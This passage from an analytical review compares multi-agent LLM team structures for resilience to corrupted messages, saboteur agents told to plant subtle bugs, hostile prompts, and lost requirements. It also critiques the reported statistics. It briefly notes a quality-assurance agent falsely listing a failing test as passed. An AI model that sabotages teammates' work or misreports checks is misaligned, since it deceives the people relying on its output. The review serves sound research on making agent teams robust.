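Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, also object that earlier comparisons change a whole framework at once. Their experiment changed one link. Two teams had the same five roles, worker prompts, tools and models, and wrote reports on the same 43 laptops. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in one team, but could only comment in the other.

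A panel of language models rated reports from the team without this authority slightly more useful, at 4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62 for the team whose manager could demand revisions. The accuracy of the technical specifications did not clearly differ. The team with the stronger manager used about 50% more tokens, and its reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The experiment had no planted errors, so it does not test resilience, but it suggests that giving an agent authority over others adds little when there is no fault to catch.

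*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order, with flat teams outperforming hierarchies. The experiment kept every agent honest but dropped, shortened or corrupted messages between them. It included more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

Almost all of the flat teams' advantage arose when the damaged message carried evidence to the agent that checked the work or made the decision. That evidence could often reach the agent by another route in a flat team, but usually not in a chain or hierarchy. A better model can spot a suspicious figure, but it can't recover one it never received. Switching the base model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to a flat structure rescued 19.3 to 27.0%.

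The two rankings are compatible if the protection comes from having a second copy of what the final agent needs. MAD's judge receives another debater's answer, and the final agent in Zhou and colleagues' flat teams has another path to the evidence. A hierarchy with one worker per subtask has neither. An engineer could also add a second copy to a chain by starting it with two independent programmers and letting a later agent choose between their programs. Experiments that remove links from one fixed team can test this explanation more directly.

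### Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on Self-collaboration and Camel. The Challenger adds an instruction to each agent's role to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message before delivery and rewrites any that contain errors.

In an earlier version of the paper, altered messages lowered Self-collaboration's programming score from 76.2% to 40.9%, and the Challenger then raised it to 72.0%, recovering 88% of the loss. The Inspector worked better than the Challenger on Camel. The 2025 preprint reports that combining the two worked best, recovering up to 96.4% of the loss. The published abstract calls this figure a share of the errors, but it is a share of the lost score and the best of several results.

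The Challenger's results suggest that the agents could already recognise many of the errors but had no instruction to act on them. In that earlier version, the Challenger's instructions to each agent included a warning that a teammate was deliberately making mistakes, which was true in these tests. In an ordinary team, the same warning would usually be false and could lead agents to reject good work.

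The Inspector did much better than the verifier in Becker and colleagues' debates, probably in part because it corrected each message before other agents could build on it. It requires at least one additional model call for every message.

### A stronger model makes a stronger faulty agent

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, switching a team to a better base model, GPT-4o, slightly reduced the loss from altered messages but increased the loss from a rewritten role. GPT-3.5 wrote the errors in the altered messages whichever model the team ran on, so the switch improved only the agents that could correct them, and the average loss fell from 12.1 to 11.3 points. The agent with the rewritten role ran on the team's own model, so the switch made the faulty agent more capable too, and the loss rose from 11.4 to 18.2 points.

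The paper's explanation is that GPT-3.5 played the faulty agent poorly. As the conversation grew, a faulty GPT-3.5 agent often lost track of its instructions and corrected its work when others asked, or it failed to make a subtle enough mistake. GPT-4o followed the instructions more reliably.

Nearly all of the increase came from the chains, whose loss rose from 17.4 to 37.1 points. The loss barely changed in flat systems and hierarchies, perhaps because the better correctors offset the better faulty agent. With altered messages, the loss in flat systems halved, from 14.1 to 7.0 points.

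The paper's averages by task cast doubt on the size of this effect. They cover the same experiments as its averages by structure, but they show an average loss from a rewritten role of 6.0 points with GPT-3.5 and 6.1 with GPT-4o. The two sets may weight the systems differently, but that cannot explain the gap, because no task lost more than 9.3 points with GPT-4o. The chains' reported loss alone exceeds the total that the task figures allow for all the systems. One set must be wrong, or the two must include different results.

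The effect has the same direction in both sets. By task, the loss from altered messages fell from 7.7 points with GPT-3.5 to 4.4 with GPT-4o, while the loss from a rewritten role did not fall. GPT-4o therefore corrected errors from a fixed source better than GPT-3.5 did, but showed no gain when the source of the errors improved too.

### More capable engineers and more capable fixers

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and comparing two models gives little evidence about the effect of scale. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the chain experiment with ten newer open-weight models, from 0.27 to 27 billion parameters. Four agents running on the same model worked in turn on each HumanEval problem, as product manager, architect, project manager and engineer. In half of the runs, the engineer had instructions to introduce subtle bugs.

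The researchers also varied the steps after the engineer. In the plain chain, a quality-assurance agent wrote a report but no agent acted on it, so the engineer's code was final. In the extended chain, the quality-assurance agent could pass its report to a Fixer, which rewrote the code. The table shows how many of the 164 problems each team solved with an honest engineer but not with a faulty one.

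| Model | Solved with an honest engineer | Lost without a Fixer | Lost with a Fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 101 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 138 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 150 | 34 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 160 | 88 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 0.27B | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 103 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 138 | 48 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 138 | 42 | 6 |

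Without a Fixer, the largest Qwen model's team failed more than half of the problems the model could solve. It solved 44% of all problems, compared with 82% for the 4B team. With a Fixer, the largest model's team solved 97% and the 4B team solved 85%. An engineer who chose the largest model because it scored better in an honest team would therefore be right only if the chain had a working correction step.

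The smallest models lost little partly because they failed most problems anyway, as McAllister and colleagues suggest. But the 4B Qwen model solved 138 problems with an honest engineer and lost only four when the engineer was told to introduce bugs. The model probably either failed to follow that instruction or wrote bugs that the tests did not detect.

The effect also depended on the prompt. The results above come from short instructions that also supplied the first words of each response. With MetaGPT's longer original prompts, the faulty engineer lowered the 27B Qwen team's score by 39 points instead of 54, and the 2B and 4B teams lost 9 to 10 points each. The 4B Gemma team scored 10 points higher with a faulty engineer, perhaps because the more detailed instructions kept it focused on writing code.

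Whether a better model makes a team safer depends on how much of the work a faulty agent ruins and how much of that the correctors repair. If these shares are s and r, the remaining loss is s(1 − r). Between the 9B and 27B Qwen models, s rose from 21% to 54% of all problems, but the Fixer left only one problem unrepaired with each model. If r had been 90% for both, the remaining loss would have risen from about 2% to 5%. The Gemma results are closer to this case, since the 12B model lost 11 problems even with a Fixer. The paper describes the remaining losses as statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a test on 164 problems could easily miss a real loss of a few percentage points.

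Even with a Fixer, teams whose models had at least 9 billion parameters left nineteen problems unsolved. In seven, the quality-assurance agent approved the faulty code. It judged the code by reading it, and at least once it listed a test as passed that the program would have failed. In eleven, it reported a problem but the Fixer's version was still wrong. The last one, the 27B Qwen team's only loss, came from a bug in the experiment's code, which skipped the Fixer because the report happened to contain the phrase for "no issues". Running the tests would have exposed many of these errors, much as the compiler did for Self-collaboration.

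### Whether the chain was to blame

McAllister and colleagues conclude that chains in the 2025 study may have been fragile because they lacked a correction step, not because of the chain structure itself. Their results support this, since the Fixer removed most of the loss without adding any backward links. But Huang and colleagues list a tester as the agent that produces the final result in both of their chains, so those systems may already have had some chance to correct errors. The plain chain in the newer study may therefore be a harsher test than the one it was meant to repeat.

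Each agent in the extended chain also reads everything written before it, whereas an agent in a strict chain would read only the previous message. The Fixer can therefore compare the faulty code with three honest plans, which give it a second source to check against, like the one MAD's judge had. In one example, all three plans contained the correct limit for a loop, the engineer's code stopped one step too early, and the quality-assurance agent noticed the error.

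Those plans would offer less protection against a faulty architect or product manager, which the study did not test, because every later agent would start from the same bad design. The earlier tests on MetaGPT suggest that this does more damage than a faulty engineer. The HumanEval problems are also short enough for one agent to check in full. In a large codebase, a bug may depend on files that the Fixer has never read.

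## Dense and sparse communication graphs

Whole frameworks, such as MetaGPT and MAD, differ in their agents' roles and prompts as well as in the links between agents. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept one team and changed only its links. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They spoke in a fixed order and could read only agents that had already spoken. In the "fully connected" team, each agent read everyone before it, which gives 15 links. The researchers then removed links at random until only a chain of five links was left.

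### How often one wrong agent changes the answer

For each structure, the researchers collected 500 questions that the team had answered correctly. They rewrote one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong too. Their score for a structure on one question is

(1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ/√dᵢ

where N is the number of agents, Fᵢ is 1 if changing agent i's output flips the final answer between right and wrong and 0 if it does not, and dᵢ is the number of links agent i has. The score was highest in the fully connected team and up to 19% lower in the chain.

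This score gives less weight to agents with many links, so it differs from the share of errors that flipped the answer. In the fully connected team, every agent has five links, so each flip counts as 0.45. In the chain, the two end agents have one link and the other four have two, so a flip counts as 1 or 0.71, with an average of 0.80. If errors flipped the answer equally often in both structures, the chain's score would be 80% higher than the fully connected team's. It was lower, so the share of errors that flipped the answer must have fallen by more than 19%. If the 19% is a relative reduction and a flip was equally likely whichever agent was wrong, that share would have fallen by about 55%.

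However, each structure in the experiment had its own set of questions, so some of the difference could come from the questions. Some correct answers might also have become wrong on a second run without any planted error, and a control run would have shown how many.

### Why a moderate number of links may be best

Shen and colleagues ran a companion experiment on 500 questions that the team had answered wrongly. They put the correct answer into one agent's prompt and checked whether the final answer became right. The score was lowest in the chain and 10.5% higher in the fully connected team. On the same assumptions as before, the share of answers corrected would have about doubled. Extra links therefore spread both errors and corrections.

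The team's accuracy was highest at moderate sparsity, which Shen and colleagues explain as a balance between the two effects. A middle structure is best only if the benefit of extra links levels off sooner than the harm. If each extra link added a constant amount of benefit and a constant amount of harm, one of the two extremes would be best. The benefit could level off sooner if one reading of a good argument is enough to convince an agent, while a wrong answer becomes more persuasive each time another agent repeats it.

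Shen and colleagues also compared structures on six standard tests without planting any errors. The teams ran on GPT-4o, and an extra agent summarised the discussion and gave the final answer. The random graphs in the table have a moderate number of links.

| Test | Questions | Chain | Random graph | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 153 | 83.0% | 84.3% | 82.4% |
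| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 88.3% | 86.9% | 80.1% |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 254 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| MultiArith (mathematics) | 600 | 93.3% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 1,000 | 87.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 79.0% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 85.3% | 82.2% |

The random graph did best of the three on four tests, but it beat the chain by less than one percentage point on average, and by two questions on MMLU. The evidence against connecting every agent to every other is stronger. On GSM8K, the largest test, the fully connected team was 8 points less accurate than the chain. In another comparison, on 1,000 MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 chains beat fully connected teams by 1.5 to 2.4 points with five, seven and nine agents. With nine agents, the chain also cost about half as much to run.

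In the same paper, simple structures such as the chain and the tree lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy when the researchers inserted a hostile prompt into one GPT-4o agent. A chain has only one route from each agent to the next, so a hostile agent in the middle can corrupt everything the later agents receive. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in experiments with damaged messages. A chain can therefore limit how many agents read an error but still leave the final agent with no other source of information.

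Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around agents that often make mistakes. They built a program called EIB-Learner that chooses the links for each question. It uses two graph neural networks, models that update each agent's description using its neighbours' descriptions. One works on a chain and the other on a fully connected graph, and the program blends their estimates of which agents to link. EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% on the six tests, compared with 90.0% for G-Designer, the best earlier method, and lost only 1.24% under the hostile prompt.

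Removing the fully connected half of EIB-Learner lowered its average on three of the tests from 91.1% to 87.5%, while removing the chain half lowered it to 89.3%. Spreading good answers therefore seems to have helped more than containing bad ones, at least when nobody had planted an error. The method also depends on predicting which agents will be accurate. A usually accurate agent may still read a false document, and it would then spread the error through its many links.

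### Whether extra links add exposure or divide it

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, every link carried the sender's whole response, so a team with more links also had more text to read. Niu and colleagues point out in their July 2026 paper that the effect of extra links depends on this choice of communication budget.

Suppose that an agent asserts a false claim. Let q be the chance that one exposure to the claim leads a reader to adopt it, and let τ be the average number of exposures that each link delivers while the sender keeps asserting it. If every agent has k links, the sender initially causes an average of

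R = qτk

new adoptions. R is the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics. A claim tends to spread at first if R is above one and to die out if R is below one.

Suppose that the sender can deliver only b exposures in total, however many links it has. Each of its k links then delivers b/k exposures, so R = q × (b/k) × k = qb, which does not depend on k.

For example, suppose each reader of a false message adopts the claim with probability 0.3. If every link carries one full message, a sender with two links causes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 adoptions on average, and a sender with five links causes 1.5. If the sender can write only two messages and chooses the recipients at random, the average is 0.6 in both cases. With five links, each neighbour has a 40% chance of receiving a message and therefore a 12% chance of adopting the claim, which gives 5 × 0.12 = 0.6.

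| Communication budget | Adoptions with two links | Adoptions with five links |
|---|---|---|
| One full message on every link | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Two messages in total | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Debate systems usually show each message to every connected agent, so with extra links each message reaches more agents. A fixed budget better describes a system where agents write to colleagues individually and have limited turns. Limiting message length would probably not have the same effect, because a wrong year can be as clear in a short message as in a long one.

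The base model affects this calculation through q. In a hypothetical example from Niu and colleagues, q determines whether any safe structure exists. Each of 32 agents takes a majority vote over its own answer and one from every neighbour. If each answer is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With τ set to 0.12, R stays below one only if each agent has fewer than 1/(0.12q) neighbours.

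At q = 1/3, this limit is 25, so any number of neighbours from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. At q = 2/3, the limit is 12.5 and no structure meets both. At q = 1/6, even the fully connected group meets both. A model that is harder to mislead therefore allows a denser graph. These numbers are illustrative. Agents that share a base model would need more neighbours than this to reach 90%, if they could reach it at all, because their errors are not independent.

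The researchers also simulated the spread of a claim among 32 agents, counting an outbreak when at least seven agents asserted it. With τ again set to 0.12 for every link and q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when each agent had 16 neighbours and 19.6% when each had 30, as R rose from 0.64 to 1.20. With a fixed budget and q = 2/3, R was 1.2 at every density, but the outbreak rate varied between 15.8% and 28.2%. The cancellation therefore keeps the average number of early adoptions constant, but outbreaks can still be more likely in some structures than in others.

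### Reproduction numbers for false claims

Experimenters can measure a claim's reproduction number by planting the claim in one agent and counting the neighbours that adopt it directly from that agent. When Niu and colleagues did this with grok-4.3, the count rose with the number of neighbours because the displayed reliability scores determined how each agent responded.

In the 12 questions that were followed until the claim stopped spreading, it reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and a third when each had four or five. It could not reach more than a third because the remaining agents' reliability scores led them to reject it or stay undecided. In the fully connected group, the claim stopped spreading after one step even though the reproduction number was above one. A threshold of one is therefore a poor guide to spread in a group of six. Networks of 10,000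 agents are closer to what the theory assumes.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports reproduction numbers for six agents under attack, running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The numbers were 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a fully connected group and 1.21 in a scale-free network. The paper concludes that false claims fade in the ring and sustain themselves in the other two structures. A scale-free network has a few agents with very many links and many agents with few. Six agents can hardly show this pattern, so the third structure is better described as a small group with a hub.

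These reproduction numbers are calculated from estimated probabilities, not from counts of adoptions. The paper's formula estimates the probability that one agent adopts another's claim, sums these estimates and divides by the number of agents. Each estimate depends on the source's confidence, how much the two agents disagree and a term for the graph's influence. Because the formula includes the graph's structure, a ring and a hub could have different reproduction numbers even if their agents behaved identically.

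Several reported figures also conflict:

- A single agent has a reproduction number of 0.34, although it has no peers to pass a claim to. The paper gives the same value for six agents without an attack in one table, and 0.04 for that condition in another.
- The paper defines amplification as the error rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first. In an attack on the system's fact-checker, the rate rose from 0.089 to 0.164, which is a factor of 1.84, but the reported factor is 1.45.
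- The paper counts 31,608 agent outputs for 1,317 questions, or 24 per question. Six agents produce 30 outputs in a single five-round run, and the paper describes 100 runs of each configuration.
- One table includes Qwen2.5-7B, which is not among the models in the experimental setup.

Some of these could be reporting errors, but they make it impossible to tell how the reproduction numbers relate to what the agents wrote. The difference between 0.86 and 1.21 is therefore not good evidence about communication structure. The ring's low value agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that fewer errors spread in sparse graphs, but that finding needs support from a more reliable source.

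### When the ranking of structures changes with the model

A structure that works well with one base model may work badly with another. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring a different outcome, the share of a malicious user's harmful requests that a team completed. The study compared a single agent with teams of four specialists arranged in a star, a chain or a mesh, in which any agent can hand work to any other. The star also had a coordinator. The table shows completion rates for 100 harmful browser tasks.

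| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-4o, the mesh was by far the safest team structure, but with Llama 70B it was about as unsafe as the star. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the tasks in any of these structures, so its results give almost no basis for ranking them.

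The ranking also changed with the task. On harmful coding tasks, GPT-4o's completion rate was 42.5% in the chain, 20.6% in the mesh and 17.5% in the star, so the star went from the least safe structure to the safest. GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 1.2%. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.4's rate was 11.4% in the chain and 6.8% in both the star and the mesh. These rates exceed the 3% ceiling that the paper's discussion of structures gives for GPT-5.4 without limiting it to certain kinds of task. The desktop set has only 44 tasks, so the difference between 11.4% and 6.8% is two tasks.

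Hagag and colleagues suggest that the mesh did well in GPT-4o's browser tests because each agent saw the whole request and could refuse it, while specialists in the star saw only small pieces. If so, the results depended on how much of the request each agent saw, and only indirectly on the number of links. However, GPT-4o completed 81% of harmless browser tasks in the mesh, compared with 98% in the star.

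Completing a harmful request is different from adopting a false belief. An agent can understand a harmful request and still carry it out, and whether it refuses depends largely on its safety training. GPT-5.4's low rates of completing harmful requests therefore do not show that its teams would reject a false document. The results also show that a ranking of structures based on one model may not hold for another, and that structure makes little difference when a model rarely fails in any of them. Structure also matters little in Niu and colleagues' calculation when q is low enough, because every structure is then safe.

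### A structural score that no model can change

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue that the structure of interactions limits collective behaviour more than the models' ability does. They first studied Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where 93.5% of posts received no reply and a few very active agents dominated the discussions. They then ran discussions with 22 models from ten vendors. Agents talked in pairs, threes or fives, or in a star in which one agent joined every conversation.

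Lu and colleagues' main measure is the Hyperedge Irreducibility Score. For each group of at least three agents, it equals one minus a measure of how unequally the members take part in groups overall. A group scores 1 if all its members belong to the same number of groups, and less if one member belongs to many more than the others. When agents talked in pairs, the score was the same for every model. In the other structures, it differed between models by less than 0.01 within each round of experiments. Lu and colleagues present this as evidence that the bottleneck does not depend on the model.

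The score could not have varied much, because it depends only on how the experimenters assigned agents to groups. Pairs are too small for the formula, so they score zero with every model. Agents that wrote random text would have received the same scores. Lu and colleagues describe the score as a property of the network that does not depend on the agents' abilities, so its stability is not evidence about the models.

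The agents' behaviour varied between models. The agents discussed whether everyone should always state their confidence and number their points, and an agent counted as a supporter if its final support score was above 50 out of 100. Under identical conditions, the share of supporters ranged from about zero with GLM-5 to about 100% with GPT-5.4 and Seed-OSS-36B. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that structure sets which outcomes are possible and the model determines which one occurs. But such a wide range under the same conditions is strong evidence that the base model matters.

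Their causal evidence that structure has an effect comes from 1,040 simulations without language models. When 5% of 100 simulated agents supported a norm at the start, support ended at 91% if the agents met in pairs and at 2% if they met in threes. When 15% supported it at the start, support ended at 97% in groups of three.

The simulations changed both the group size and the rule for adopting the norm. In pairs, a supporter had a 5% chance per round of persuading its partner. In threes, an agent adopted the norm only when both of the others supported it. The adoption rule alone could therefore explain the large difference. The rule for threes also poorly describes the frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested, since a single peer was enough to influence the models' choices.

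Even if this result were sound, it would not apply directly to misleading context. Lu and colleagues treat wide adoption of the norm as successful coordination, but wide adoption of a false claim is a failure. A structure that requires several peers to agree before an agent changes its mind could stop a useful norm from spreading, but it could also protect the group from one agent's error.

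## False beliefs and lost constraints in software pipelines

In one test run of AgentCollabBench, an agent running on GPT 4.1 mini told a second agent that every container image had to come from an approved private registry, and labelled this a "Critical Security Constraint". The second agent merged that message with one from a third agent and wrote a deployment file that specified how many copies to run, how to update them and how much memory they could use, but left out the registry rule. The verified container image in the benchmark's introductory example is lost in the same way.

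The file would pass a test for completeness and validity. A study that tracks only planted errors would also miss the problem, because no agent had asserted anything false. Mazumder and colleagues therefore measure the loss of true information separately from the spread of false information.

### Tasks and measures

The benchmark has 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software). Teams have two to six agents, and each task uses one of five communication structures: a chain, a branching tree, a converging graph, a fully connected group or a "custom" graph that contains loops. The researchers wrote 39 of the tasks themselves. Gemini 3 Flash drafted the other 861, and two people independently reviewed each one.

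To measure the spread of false beliefs, a separate model judges the replies that follow a planted false claim. The falsehood rate is

replies that treat the claim as true / all replies exposed to the claim

A reply can rely on a claim without repeating it. In one task, the false claim was that two services communicated on port 8080. An agent asked whether the traffic went in both directions so it could set up the firewall. This counted as relying on the claim because the agent's plan assumed the port was correct.

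To measure the loss of true information, the researchers gave the first agent a unique label, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, and searched every agent's output for that exact text. The first agent is in layer 0, and every later agent is one layer below the deepest agent it reads. The survival rate is

deepest layer where the label appears / deepest layer in the graph

A chain of four agents has layers 0 to 3. If the label appears in the third agent's output but not in the fourth's, it scores 2/3.

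Failure rates were lower on the benchmark's other two measures. Agents broke a rule in their instructions at their peers' invitation in 0.9% of turns with Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B and 10.1% with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Between 2.6% and 4.9% of private labels from one task appeared in the next, with no clear difference between any two models.

### Results by model and structure

The first figure in each cell is the survival rate and the second is the falsehood rate, both in percent.

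| Structure | GPT 4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 75.9 / 18.5 | 83.9 / 24.1 | 97.4 / 16.7 | 48.3 / 55.9 |
| Branching tree | 77.4 / 19.8 | 76.1 / 21.2 | 91.1 / 18.7 | 49.3 / 33.2 |
| Converging graph | 49.4 / 7.1 | 64.4 / 15.5 | 81.7 / 15.5 | 20.7 / 25.6 |
| Fully connected | 100 / 22.6 | 100 / 29.9 | 100 / 27.1 | 100 / 49.2 |
| Custom graph | 96.2 / 20.3 | 96.2 / 19.2 | 99.0 / 25.4 | 90.4 / 37.7 |
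| All tasks | 80.3 / 17.7 | 84.5 / 22.0 | 94.0 / 20.7 | 62.6 / 40.3 |

Llama had the worst overall falsehood and survival rates. The other three models had similar falsehood rates, and the differences could be due to chance. Qwen clearly had the best survival rate. GPT 4.1 mini had the lowest falsehood rate but only the third-best survival rate, so a model that is relatively hard to mislead may still be poor at passing on what it has read.

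The falsehood rate depends heavily on how plausible the false claim is. In a separate test with Llama, the rate rose from 40.1% for the least plausible claims to 59.5% for moderately plausible ones and 81.1% for the most plausible. That 41-point range is almost twice the gap between the best and worst models in the main test.

The judging is also uncertain. Two people who labelled the same replies agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply relied on a false claim. The researchers compared two judge models' labels with human labels, but the reported rates come from a third judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The gap between Llama and the other three models is large enough that some judging errors would not erase it, but such errors could erase the gaps among those three.

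### How much variance structure explains

Mazumder and colleagues report that structure explains 7 to 40% of the variance in survival, depending on the model. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. The share explained by structure is the part that disappears when each score is compared with the average for its own structure rather than with the overall average.

Suppose ten labels pass through each of two structures, and all ten survive in the first but only five in the second. If we count survival as 1 and loss as 0, the overall average is 0.75 and the variance is 0.1875. The variance around each structure's own average is zero in the first and 0.25 in the second, which averages 0.125. Structure explains the difference of 0.0625, a third of the total variance. The other two thirds are unexplained because knowing that a label is in the second structure is not enough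 to predict whether it will survive.

Structure explains only 0.3% of the variance in false beliefs with Qwen, 0.9% with Gemini, 2.4% with GPT 4.1 mini and 4.8% with Llama. The effect is statistically significant only for Llama, whose falsehood rate was 55.9% in chains and 25.6% in converging graphs. Even this 30-point difference explains little of the variance because results varied so much between tasks with the same structure.

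The share explained also depends on which structures are compared. Fully connected teams had a survival rate of 100% with every model, even Llama, and the rate for custom graphs was nearly as high. Mazumder and colleagues attribute this to the direct links between agents, so no agent has to relay the label to another. A high score may also be easier to get in fully connected teams. The rule for numbering layers starts with agents that have no incoming links, which these teams lack, so it is unclear what depth the score measures there.

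The estimates below show roughly how much structure and model each explain when the scores of all four models are pooled. They are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations of the scores, whereas the paper's figures use ranks.

| Outcome | Structures included | Explained by structure | Explained by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | All five | 20% | 10% |
| Survival | Chain, tree and converging graph | 5% | 19% |
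| False beliefs | All five | 2% | 6% |

Across all five structures, structure explains twice as much of the variance in survival as the model does. Among the three structures where agents must relay the label, the model explains almost four times as much as structure. Much of the model's share comes from Llama. Without Llama, structure and model each explain about 6% of the variance in survival among those three structures, and the model explains almost none of the variance in false beliefs.

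Where possible, engineers may therefore gain a lot by changing the structure so that every agent reads the source of a requirement directly. If the work has to pass from agent to agent, the choice of model matters at least as much as the structure in these results.

### Losses when inputs merge

Converging graphs had the lowest survival rate with every model. To find where the labels disappeared, the researchers checked, for each link whose sender had written the label, whether the receiver wrote it too.

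| Model | Lost per hop in chains | Lost per hop in converging graphs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% | 16% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 16% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65% | 1.6 |

These losses compound over several hops. If hops are independent, a label with a 16% chance of being lost at each hop survives three hops 59% of the time. At 33% per hop, it survives 30% of the time.

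Qwen has the highest ratio because it lost few labels in chains. It performed best of the four models in both structures. Per hop, it lost no larger a share of labels in converging graphs than GPT 4.1 mini lost in chains.

The paper's explanation is that an agent with several inputs tends to drop a requirement that appears in only one of them. In one case, one of the three messages an agent received required the team to keep raw data for 97 days and replace personal details with pseudonyms. The agent wrote a detailed plan for the data pipeline that included neither requirement. An agent in a chain has only one input, so nothing from another branch can displace what that input contains.

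Merging caused about half of the failures in converging graphs. Across the four models, the label failed to reach the final layer in 90 runs. In 47 of these, the merging agent received the label but did not write it. In 22, the label never reached the merging agent, nearly always because the first agent had not mentioned it. In the other 21, the merging agent wrote the label but a later agent dropped it.

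The search for exact text may overstate these losses, because it counts a label as lost even if an agent replaced it with a plain description of the same requirement. The researchers found no words from the label in any of the 47 merged outputs, which rules out a partial copy but not a paraphrase. In the two cases they describe in detail, the requirement itself was also missing.

A merging agent could list the requirements from each input before combining them, so that a later agent can check that none has been lost. Mazumder and colleagues suggest repeating constraints explicitly at merging points but have not tested this.

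### Losing a truth and spreading a falsehood

Converging graphs also had the lowest falsehood rate with every model. One possible explanation is that agents drop whatever appears in only one input, which would remove both true requirements and planted falsehoods. This explanation is tentative because structure had no significant effect on false beliefs for three of the models, but it fits Shen and colleagues' finding that removing links from a fixed team reduced the spread of both errors and corrections.

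Structure should affect whether a label survives more than it affects the falsehood rate, because a label is lost if any agent on its route fails to pass it on intact. The falsehood rate is an average over many replies, so one agent that rejects the claim lowers it only slightly.

The falsehood rate also misses part of structure's effect, because it counts only replies exposed to the claim. If a denser structure exposes twice as many agents and the same share believe the claim, twice as many agents are misled but the rate stays the same. Niu and colleagues' experiment with grok-4.3 showed this pattern. The weak effect of structure in AgentCollabBench is therefore good evidence that structure has little influence on whether an exposed agent believes a claim, but poor evidence about how structure affects the number of agents a claim reaches.

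The two measures also differ in strictness. A true label counts as surviving only if agents pass it on word for word, but an agent can count as adopting a falsehood without repeating it. This difference in scoring could explain some of the contrast in the Llama results, where the average label got less than halfway down the chain, yet more than half of the exposed replies in chains relied on the planted falsehood.

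### Whether reliability is a structural problem

Mazumder and colleagues conclude that "multi-agent reliability is fundamentally a structural problem", and that more intelligent models cannot replace good architecture. This conclusion fits the loss of information much better than the spread of falsehoods, where structure explained less than 5% of the variance with every model.

Even for lost information, structure mattered less with better models. It explained 40% of the variance in survival with Llama, 23% with GPT 4.1 mini, 15% with Gemini and 7% with Qwen. Overall survival rates rose in the same order, from Llama to Qwen. Hagag and colleagues similarly found that structure made little difference to how models handled harmful requests when a model rarely failed.

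In converging graphs, Qwen's survival rate was 61 points higher than Llama's. The difference between chains and converging graphs was 16 to 28 points, depending on the model. Qwen's rate in converging graphs (81.7%) was also higher than GPT 4.1 mini's in chains (75.9%). A better model can therefore make up for a worse structure, although Qwen still lost far more in converging graphs than in chains.

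None of the four models was close to the best available when the researchers checked Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. Qwen was 113th, GPT 4.1 mini 134th, Gemini 135th and Llama 283rd. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether merging still causes large losses with the best models.

More capable models have also had trouble working together. *CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of coding agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about 50% lower than when one agent did both agents' work. Their messages were often vague, late or inaccurate. The results do not separate lost requirements from other failures, and these models are no longer the newest.

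### Each task has its own structure

Each task in AgentCollabBench has only one structure, so comparing chains with converging graphs also means comparing different tasks. Mazumder and colleagues chose this design because engineers match structures to the work. For example, a code review naturally forms a chain, and forcing it into another shape could cause failures that a real system would not have.

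This makes the tasks more realistic but weakens the causal claim. The researchers balanced the structures by field and complexity, and a comparison of 25 tasks per structure gave similar results, with structure explaining 8 to 41% of the variance in survival. However, balancing cannot remove differences in content. Tasks written for a converging graph may contain more competing requirements, which would make any single requirement easier to lose whatever the structure.

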